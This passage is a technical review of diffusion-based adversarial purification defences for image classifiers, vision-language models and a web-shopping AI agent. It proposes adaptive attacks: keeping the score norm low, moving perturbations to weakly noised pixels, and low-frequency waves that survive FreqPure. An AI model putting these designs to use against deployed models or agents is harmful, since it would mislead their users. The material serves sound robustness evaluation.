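The sigmoid rule lowered robust accuracy in some tests, by at most 1.10 points, for the eight rounds under BPDA+EOT. The linear rule lowered it in all six CIFAR-10 tests with the ℓ∞ budget, by up to 4.11 points, and in three of the six with the ℓ2 budget. With the linear rule, DiffPure gained 3.26 points of standard accuracy and lost 1.63 points of robust accuracy.

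Even that may be a better tradeoff than lowering a fixed timestep. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, going from 150 steps to 100 raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.9. At that rate, a 3.26-point gain in standard accuracy would lower robust accuracy by about five points. The sweep used a different purifier, so this is only a rough guide, but SSNI looks useful if the attacks used to test it were strong enough.

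Estimating the norm added about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100. With DiffPure, the time per image rose from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet. The reported times show no saving from using fewer steps, although in principle an image that needs half the steps should take about half as long to denoise.

### Attacks that make an image look clean

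An attacker can also target the per-input rule itself. If a perturbation fools the classifier and also keeps the score norm low, the defence will add little noise and may leave the perturbation intact.

SSNI's appendices describe two adaptive attacks. At every iteration, the PGD+EOT attack computes t(x) for the current image, then holds it fixed while averaging the classifier's gradient over 20 noise draws. The attack therefore uses the same timestep as the defence, but the published algorithm has no way to steer it. The loss measures only misclassification and has no term for lowering the score norm. The BPDA+EOT attack also recomputes t(x), but its approximate gradient contains no information about the timestep either.

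The surrogate gradient was a further approximation. The example CIFAR-10 commands in tmlr-group's official *SSNI* code give the attacker 20 denoising steps and the defence 100. This setting is reasonable for a fixed-timestep purifier, but it doesn't test the estimator.

A direct test would have the attacker maximise

L(x + δ) − λ · ‖EPS(x + δ)‖

within the budget, where L is the classification loss and λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to looking clean. The second term is easy to optimise, because its gradient needs only a backward pass through the score network at each small noise level, not through the whole reverse process.

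Lowering the norm could help the attacker a lot. In the illustrative table, reducing it from 140 to 100 cuts the timestep from 88 to 50. When Liu and Wei gave the attacker all the noise values, robust accuracy was 23.7% at 100 steps and 8.6% at 50. But the attacker would have to use part of the budget to lower the norm, which leaves less for fooling the classifier. SSNI's tests don't show which effect is larger.

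Early evidence suggests that attackers can keep the norm low. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* found higher norms for attacked images "except for joint attacks", which target both the score network and the classifier. A defender using the norm should worry most about these attacks.

A defender can run this test with several values of λ and record t(x) for every clean and attacked image. If the attacked images receive timesteps as low as the clean ones, the estimator has failed, even if the classifier still labels most of them correctly. It also helps to attack the purifier with t fixed at the lowest value the rule normally gives to clean images, then check which t(x) the rule gives the resulting images. Any that still receive a low timestep can be used unchanged against the real defence. An attacker could also raise the norm, but this does limited damage because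 t(x) can't exceed t* + b.

### Adding noise until an embedding settles

DiffCAP, introduced by Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, uses no score norm and no preset timestep. It protects vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. Such a model converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. DiffCAP adds noise in steps of 0.01 and computes the embedding after each step with CLIP, a widely used image encoder. It stops when

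cos(φ(x(t)), φ(x(t + 0.01))) ≥ 0.96

where φ(x) is the embedding and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A diffusion model then denoises the image from that point.

To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise step by step to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. At each step they measured how similar each image's embedding was to its embedding at the previous step. Once the similarities of the clean and attacked images were statistically indistinguishable, they took the mean clean similarity as the threshold. The threshold was 0.958 ± 0.003 across different sample sizes and random seeds, and between 0.956 and 0.967 for five CLIP encoders.

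#### What a settled embedding means

A settled embedding doesn't prove that the perturbation is gone. Fu and colleagues show that an upper bound on the expected change per step shrinks as noise accumulates, in proportion to

δ · β(t) · √(α(t) / (1 − α(t)))

where δ is now the step size and β(t) the rate at which noise enters. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the image was attacked. Embeddings should eventually settle for any input, including one that has become almost pure noise.

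Their other theorem adapts the randomized-smoothing guarantee to find a timestep beyond which an attacked image regains its original label, but it doesn't explain the results either. For a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 on a 224×224 image, and a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies, the underlying smoothing condition requires t ≈ 0.45, whereas DiffCAP usually stopped well before t = 0.075. The theorem also assumes that the classifier still favours the right label at every noise level up to t = 1, where hardly anything of the image remains.

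DiffCAP's stopping rule can stop adding noise too early. In the published pseudocode, DiffCAP denoises the earlier of the two images it has just compared, so if the first comparison already passes the threshold, the input receives no noise. An attacker would look for a perturbed image whose embedding hardly changes when a little noise is added. For perturbation budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum timestep of 0.04 by hand, which limits this problem but requires the defender to know the budget.

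#### Results and comparison with fixed timesteps

The table shows results against attackers who knew the model but not the purifier. The first two rows are for LLaVA, a vision-language model, and the other two are for CLIP used as a classifier. CIDEr measures how well a caption matches captions written by people, and the other scores are percentages.

| Task | Input | No defence | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
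|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | Clean | 115.5 | 106.5 | 120.4 |
| | Attacked, 4/255 | 3.1 | 105.0 | 116.9 |
| TextVQA, questions about text in photographs | Clean | 37.1 | 20.9 | 28.3 |
| | Attacked, 4/255 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet-R | Clean | 87.9 | 81.0 | 87.2 |
| | Attacked, 4/255 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| CalTech101 | Clean | 83.3 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| | Attacked, 4/255 | 0.0 | 83.1 | 80.9 |

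DiffCAP beat DiffPure on three of the four tasks and took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Both lost a lot of accuracy on TextVQA, where the answer depends on small lettering that noise easily destroys.

The comparison doesn't establish that adapting to each input caused the gain, because DiffCAP also adds less noise on average. Fu and colleagues cite 0.075 as DiffPure's tuned timestep for ℓ∞ attacks. That value comes from a passage in the DiffPure paper that almost certainly swaps the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 settings, and it applies to CIFAR-10, not to these datasets. Fu and colleagues also tried a smaller fixed timestep with LLaVA on COCO. The table shows DiffCAP's lead over each fixed timestep in CIDEr points.

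| Attack budget | Lead over a fixed 0.020 | Lead over a fixed 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| 4/255 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| 8/255 | 18.2 | 11.7 |

At the two smaller budgets, reducing the fixed timestep removed about half of DiffCAP's lead. A fixed timestep between 0.020 and 0.075 might do better still. The table doesn't include the obvious comparison at 8/255, a fixed timestep of 0.04, which is the minimum DiffCAP used.

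#### The adaptive attack on DiffCAP

Fu and colleagues also attacked the complete defence with BPDA+EOT, using a perturbation budget of 8/255, 50 iterations, three noise draws and 100 images per dataset. LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 122.2 on clean images to 114.9. The largest relative drops were in question answering. For example, the score of OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, fell from 47.1% to 39.5% on the VQAv2 dataset.

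They argue that this attack fully exploits knowledge of the encoder, the stopping rule and the threshold. But BPDA replaced the gradient of the whole purifier with the identity, so the attack ran the stopping rule but had no gradient showing how to trigger it early. BPDA also greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10, so a high score under it is weak evidence of robustness. Averaging over draws should help the attacker, yet OpenFlamingo's COCO score was higher with averaging (83.4) than without (79.9). The attack was probably too weak, although with only 100 images the difference could be due to chance.

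### Purifying only the inputs that look attacked

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) uses a simpler kind of rule, which chooses between two treatments. Its method, detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), protects detectors that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Strong purification is especially harmful for this task because it can erase the faint artefacts that reveal a fake.

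DGAP first purifies a recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. Light purification changes the score of an attacked recording far more than that of an unattacked one. If the change stays below a threshold calibrated on unattacked recordings, DGAP passes the original to the detector. Otherwise, it purifies the original at one fixed, much stronger level. Kayhan and Yan report that DGAP beat nine existing defences on three detectors, hardly affected unattacked recordings, and remained effective against an attacker who knew the defence.

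The accuracy of any such gate follows from its two error rates. Let f be the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake and m the share of attacked inputs it misses. If these mistakes are unrelated to how hard an input is to classify, then

S = (1 − f) · S₀ + f · S₁

R = m · R₀ + (1 − m) · R₁

where S₀ and R₀ are standard and robust accuracy without purification, and S₁ and R₁ are the same with it. Take 95.19% and 0% for the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and Lee and Kim's 90.07% and 46.84% for DiffPure. With f = 5% and m = 10%, the gate gives 94.9% standard and 42.2% robust accuracy. If an attacker learns to pass the gate half the time, robust accuracy falls to 23.4% while standard accuracy stays the same. Every missed attack reaches the undefended classifier, so the miss rate has to come from an attack that targets the gate.

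A gate like DGAP's is therefore riskier than SSNI's sigmoid rule, which still gives an average clean-looking image half of the maximum timestep. The defender can reduce the risk by adding some noise to unflagged inputs, but this lowers standard accuracy somewhat.

### Settings that all inputs still share

None of these rules removes the need to tune something globally.

| Rule | What it measures | Settings shared by all inputs |
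|---|---|---|
| Score-norm threshold (2021) | Score norm | The threshold and the noise on each side of it |
| SSNI | Length of the averaged score | t*, bias, highest reference level (20 steps), and temperature for the sigmoid rule |
| DiffCAP | Change in the embedding per noise step | Similarity threshold (0.96), step size (0.01), and minimum timestep for larger budgets |
| DGAP | Change in the detector's score after light purification | Light level, strong level and threshold |

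SSNI takes t* most directly from earlier work. For DiffPure it uses the 2022 settings, which differ between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, so the defender still has to know which kind of attack to expect. If 150 steps is better than 100 under stronger ℓ∞ attacks, SSNI's maximum on CIFAR-10 is also too low, unless the bias compensates.

DGAP's strong level is also a fixed timestep for every flagged input. DiffCAP is the only one of the four methods without a tuned t*, apart from the minimum for larger budgets. But when it stops depends on both its threshold and its step size. Smaller steps change the embedding less, so the same threshold stops the process earlier. A defender who changes the step size therefore has to recalibrate the threshold.

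### Comparing at equal standard accuracy

A per-input rule should be compared with a fixed timestep that lowers performance on clean inputs by the same amount. Otherwise, the rule may look better only because the fixed timestep was badly chosen. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for an AI agent that reads web pages.

The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose one of five products on a web-shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per colour value, enough to be visible, and designed some of the perturbations to survive compression and rescaling. For each purifier, Lin and colleagues found the fixed noise level whose drop in clean performance came closest to the purifier's without exceeding it. On these pages, estimating the noise level from the input made the agent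 no more robust than using the fixed level.

The attackers in this comparison didn't know about the purifier, so they weren't trying to fool its estimator. A per-input rule should do best in this situation, but Lin and colleagues conclude that a purifier for such inputs should not rely on estimating how strong a perturbation is.

The result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. The perturbation was eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and covered one photo on a large page, whereas SSNI was designed for small perturbations that cover the whole image. The development set also had only 60 attacked pages. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the result, because Lin and colleagues first reproduced SSNI's standard accuracy on ImageNet, getting 72.3% against the published 70.3%. They also reproduced DiffCAP's scores on clean and attacked images.

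The two rules reduced accuracy on clean web-shop pages only slightly, by 2.5 points for SSNI and 1.0 for DiffCAP. Both used two denoising steps, but SSNI took 12.35 seconds per purification and DiffCAP took 0.57, so nearly all of SSNI's time must have gone into estimating the score norm. In the time SSNI needs for one purification, a defender could run about 20 with DiffCAP, or run many at a fixed level and take a vote.

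## Varying the noise within one image

A single timestep applies the same noise level to every pixel and spatial frequency, even when a rule such as SSNI computes the timestep separately for each input. The alternative is to add more noise to some pixels or frequencies than to others. This helps only if the perturbation does its damage in different pixels or frequencies from those that contain the evidence for the label, because strong noise destroys both where they overlap.

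### Stronger noise where the classifier looks

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, use the classifier itself to choose the pixels that get strong noise. They reason that a perturbation does most harm in the regions the classifier attends to. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the received image and record the activations at the end of each of its main blocks.
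2. Turn each block's activations into a map of their strength, enlarge the map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above a threshold τ. A pixel marked in any block belongs to the mask.
3. Noise the masked pixels to a large timestep t_l and all others to a smaller one, t_s.
4. From t_l down to t_s, denoise only the masked pixels. At every step, fill in the others with the received image, noised to the current level.
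5. From t_s down to 0, denoise the whole image as usual.

Step 4 is a form of inpainting, in which a model fills a hole to fit its surroundings. This step is needed because the denoising network expects the same noise level everywhere. The printed equation and algorithm for this step both have the mask the wrong way round, so implementing them literally would give the attended pixels the weak noise.

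Inpainting alone gave the masked areas a matching texture but the wrong content. The known remedy is to add a step of noise and remove it again, about 20 times at each timestep. Pei and colleagues replaced these repeats with one jump of U steps back up the noise schedule and one denoising step down. For a CIFAR-10 image with ten sampling steps, this cut the time from 64 seconds to 7 and the memory from 27.4 GB to 3.4 GB. The jumps also add noise, so the total is higher than t_l and t_s alone would suggest.

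In the paper's sweep of timestep pairs, robust accuracy was highest at t_l = 0.2 and t_s = 0.05. On the linear schedule, these correspond to noise levels σ of 0.72 and 0.17, on either side of DiffPure's 0.34. For ImageNet the paper uses timesteps of 0.4 and 0.2, so even the smaller one exceeds DiffPure's 0.15. The paper sets the threshold τ to around 0.8 because a lower value damaged the image content and a higher one left too much of the perturbation. In the printed formula, however, a softmax makes the map's values sum to one, so at most one pixel could exceed 0.8, and a working version has to rescale the map before applying the threshold.

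The next table compares the method with DiffPure at three fixed timesteps. The attack was PGD+EOT, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on SVHN.

| Purifier | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 92.57% | 35.54% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 85.74% | 45.12% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 73.63% | 43.55% |
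| Divide and Conquer | 74.51% | 60.06% | 90.04% | 62.50% |

On ImageNet, the method beats the best fixed timestep by 12 points of robust accuracy and has slightly higher standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, it scored 93.16% standard accuracy, 59.38% under PGD+EOT and 80.45% under AutoAttack. The paper lists DiffPure's PGD+EOT score as 56.84%, but Lee and Kim reported 46.84%. This looks like a copying error, and both of the frequency-based papers below repeat it. With Lee and Kim's figure, the method's lead over DiffPure grows from about 2.5 points to about 12.5.

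Some of that lead may come from averaging rather than the mask. The method averages the classifier's output over several purifications, 20 in the official version according to Lin and colleagues. In Lee and Kim's tests, averaging 40 purifications raised standard accuracy by eight points without any mask. The test of the mask in the method's paper left out one classifier block at a time, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points, while runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 1.25. A more direct test would remove the whole mask and keep the sampler and the averaging.

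### What happens without the mask

Lin and colleagues ran that test on the web-shop pages described earlier, with the same kind of attack on one of the five product photos. They used the ImageNet timesteps, 0.4 and 0.2, and a mask covering the 15% of the page with the strongest activations. The attackers did not know about the defence.

| Noise on the page | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
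| 0.4 inside the mask, 0.2 outside | 90.00% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 everywhere | 90.25% | 84.2% |
| 0.4 everywhere | 81.50% | 80.8% |

The mask's advantage of 3.3 points has a 95% interval from −1.7 to 9.2. On 273 separate attacked pages, the advantage shrank to 1.6 points, and a second vision-language model scored 78.3% with and without the mask. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the weak noise over the whole page.

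This setup may have limited how much the mask could help. The five product photos fill about 30% of the page, so a mask of 15% covers at most half of their area, and the rest of an attacked photo gets only the weak noise. The mask could help more in image classification when the subject fills the frame.

In another of their experiments, purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy by about as much as purifying the whole page (1.05 times as much, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.16). Purifying everything except the photos lowered it by 0.8 points, which is within error of zero. Leaving the background unpurified therefore preserved almost no accuracy, because the pixels the agent needs are also the ones the attacker alters. The same was true of questions about text in photographs. The overlap is less extreme in a photograph of one object, but the classifier's attention map marks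 the evidence for the label there too, and Divide and Conquer adds its strongest noise to that evidence.

### Keeping the low frequencies of the input

An image can also be divided by frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low frequencies carry the broad layout and high frequencies the fine detail. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared 512 ImageNet images with attacked versions, using several attacks, budgets and classifiers. The attacks changed both amplitude and phase more at higher frequencies.

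That finding shows that the low frequencies of an attacked image are more reliable in proportion to their size, but not that attackers avoid them. The paper measures the change in amplitude as a percentage of the original, and the amplitude of natural images falls steeply with frequency. If it falls with the square of the frequency, a perturbation of equal strength at every frequency causes a percentage change 100 times as large at frequency 10 as at frequency 1. Phase behaves similarly, since a weak wave is easier to shift than a strong one.

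Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it too spares strong low frequencies. The paper's formula for the variance of the phase error makes this concrete:

Var(Δθ) = 1 / √(1 − 1/SNR²) − 1

where SNR is the ratio of the wave's amplitude to that of the noise at the same frequency. At a ratio of 2 the typical error is about 22 degrees, and at 10 it is about 4. A uniform timestep therefore already treats frequencies differently in effect.

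The paper's method, FreqPure, goes further by restoring low frequencies from the input. It runs the forward process to t* as usual. At every reverse step the network estimates the clean image, and FreqPure edits that estimate before continuing:

- For frequencies less than D_A = 3 from zero, it replaces the estimate's amplitudes with those of the input.
- For frequencies less than D_P = 2 from zero, it keeps the phase within δ = 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the input's.

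These values were chosen on CIFAR-10 for their accuracy under PGD. In a 32×32 image, they cover 25 of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel for amplitude and nine for phase. At 256×256 pixels, the same cut-offs would cover 25 of 65,536 for amplitude, so they may not transfer between resolutions.

With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, FreqPure scored 92.19% standard accuracy, 59.39% under PGD+EOT and 77.35% under AutoAttack. Its standard and PGD+EOT scores were close to those of Divide and Conquer. On ImageNet it scored 71.88% standard and 59.77% robust accuracy. These figures are revised, according to a notice in the paper.

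At the same timestep without either edit, robust accuracy was 71.68%, so the two edits together added 5.7 points. Copying the amplitudes alone gave the same 77.35% as both edits, but lowered standard accuracy to 89.07%. Pei and colleagues measured these differences under AutoAttack. They don't show how much either edit helps against PGD+EOT, a stronger attack that lowers the complete method's robust accuracy by a further 18 points.

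### Weighting the noise by frequency band

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, keep FreqPure's reverse process and also change the forward noise. They found that common attacks concentrate in high frequencies, with a different pattern for each attack. Their rule divides the received image's spectrum into n = 8 bands, takes the average magnitude M of each, and gives it the weight

w = 1 / (M^γ + ε₀)

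where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band ten times weaker than another gets about 63 times its weight. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the defence multiplies Gaussian noise by W, pixel by pixel, before adding it at 100 forward steps.

Taken as printed, this rule doesn't put more noise into the high frequencies. If the noise in each pixel is independent and has standard deviation W, its expected power at every frequency is the same:

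E|N(u, v)|² = Σ W(h, w)²

where N is the Fourier transform of the weighted noise and the sum runs over all pixels. The map makes the noise uneven across the image, not across the spectrum. To target bands, the defence would have to multiply the noise's Fourier coefficients by the weights instead. The released code may differ from the equations. The map also changes the total amount of noise unless its mean square is one, so 100 steps with the map and 100 steps without it may not be the same noise level.

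The paper's main results use CLIP as the classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Standard accuracy was 94.14%, compared with 94.73% for CLIP alone, a gap of 0.59 points, or three images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 92.19%, which is 1.37 points, or seven images, above FreqPure, the best earlier method in the comparison at 90.82%. The 2.15-point gain that the paper reports is its lead over CLIPure.

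Most of the gain over DiffPure comes from FreqPure, as the paper's own comparison under PGD shows.

| Components | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.52% | 85.55% |
| Weighted noise only | 87.30% | 86.33% |
| FreqPure only | 91.77% | 90.17% |
| Both | 94.14% | 91.02% |

The weighted noise adds less than a point of robust accuracy in either comparison, though it adds 2.4 points of standard accuracy on top of FreqPure.

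The attack was also weak. Huang and colleagues ran PGD for 10 iterations with 10 noise draws and used AutoAttack's standard version, not the one for randomised defences. DiffPure's accuracy fell by only one point under this PGD attack. With no defence, CLIP kept 55.86% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, whereas AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The stated step size of 0.007 would explain why PGD did so much less damage, since ten steps can move an image by at most 0.07 and the perturbation budget was 0.5.

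On WideResNet-28-10, MANI-Pure reports 61.32% under PGD, about two points above FreqPure. But the FreqPure score it lists is identical to the one in the FreqPure paper, which used 200 iterations. If MANI-Pure's own score used the stated 10 iterations, the two scores are not comparable.

### Moving the perturbation to the protected parts

An attacker who knows the rule could either put the perturbation where the defence adds little noise or change which parts of the image get the noise. None of the three papers includes an attack designed to do either.

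The earlier calculation of how far apart noised copies remain shows how exposed Divide and Conquer leaves the background. If an attacker uses the full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the mask covers 15% of the image, the clean and attacked copies are 1.9 standard deviations apart inside the mask at t_l = 0.2 and 18 apart outside it at t_s = 0.05. Under DiffPure, they are 10 apart over the whole image. An ℓ∞ attacker cannot move unused budget from one pixel to another, but an ℓ2 attacker can use all of it on the background. The success of that attack depends on how much the background influences the classifier. Lin and colleagues found that the background can matter very little. On questions about text in photographs, attacks confined to the lettering succeeded on 64% of images, while attacks on an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 5%.

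Whether an attacker can move the mask is harder to test. The defence computes the mask from the attacked image, so a perturbation that raises activations in a corner could move the strong noise there. But the mask is made with a hard threshold, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack gets no signal about how to move it. A proper test would add a term to the attacker's loss that rewards low activations on the object and high ones elsewhere.

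FreqPure has a more direct weakness, because it copies low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked image at every step. A smooth wave that completes one cycle across a CIFAR-10 image with an amplitude of 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.23, larger than the average of 1.08 that Liu and Wei measured for PGD perturbations. The wave lies entirely within the protected frequencies, so FreqPure will put most of it back however large t* is. MANI-Pure inherits this weakness.

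Such a wave might not fool the classifier, and nobody has published the test on these two methods. But the low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues, described earlier, gives reason to think it could. That attack contradicts the assumption that harmful perturbations are high-frequency, though not the published scores, because its perturbations aren't limited to 8/255.

Lin and colleagues found that a median of 62% of a low-frequency perturbation's energy remained after purification at a uniform timestep of 0.4, and 91% after Divide and Conquer. Divide and Conquer still scored 87.5% against a set of perturbations that included these, so surviving energy doesn't necessarily mean a successful attack. They then attacked each purifier with gradients through the entire defence, using both pixel-level and low-frequency perturbations, and kept the worst result for each of 60 pages.

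| Noise on the page | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.4 inside the mask, 0.2 outside | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.4 inside the mask, 0.3 outside | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Increasing the noise outside the mask from 0.2 to 0.3 raised accuracy by 23 points against the informed attacker and by only two against the other. We would expect this if the informed attack had been succeeding through the weakly noised pixels, although the experiment didn't record where the harmful perturbations were. The mask itself may help somewhat. When the attack ran three times as long on 20 of the pages, accuracy fell by 15 points for uniform noise and by 2.5 for the masked version. But the two purifiers also used different numbers of denoising steps, which could explain some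 or all of the difference.

The published classifier scores have not yet been tested this way. Divide and Conquer and FreqPure were both evaluated against PGD+EOT with 200 iterations and 20 noise draws (20 iterations on ImageNet), but the attack used gradients from a shortened reverse process. Li and colleagues point out that this surrogate does not give the full gradient, and FreqPure acknowledges that accurate gradients remain difficult to compute. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) removes much of this difficulty by computing exact gradients with memory use that does not grow with the number of purification steps. A defender could use these gradients in attacks confined to the background or to low frequencies, and count an image as robust only if it is still classified correctly under both these attacks and the unrestricted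 one.

### What each method leaves to tune

| Method | Noise levels | Settings that decide where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer | t_l and t_s | Threshold τ |
| FreqPure | t* | Amplitude cut-off D_A, phase cut-off D_P, phase range δ |
| MANI-Pure | t* | Number of bands n, exponent γ, and FreqPure's three settings |

Divide and Conquer also needs a jump length U and a number of runs to average. All of the methods still require choosing a noise level, and their extra settings multiply the size of the sweep. Five candidate noise levels give ten pairs with t_s below t_l. Testing five thresholds with each pair makes 50 combinations, and each combination needs its own attack.

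Trying more combinations also makes it more likely that the best one scored highest by chance. If 50 settings are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of one point, the best looks 2.2 points better than it is on average, compared with 1.2 points in the earlier example with five settings. Several of the improvements in these papers are 2.2 points or smaller. One way to tune Divide and Conquer with less compute is to tune a single uniform timestep first, use it as t_s, and add the mask only if a larger t_l improves robust accuracy on images not used for tuning, at the same standard accuracy.
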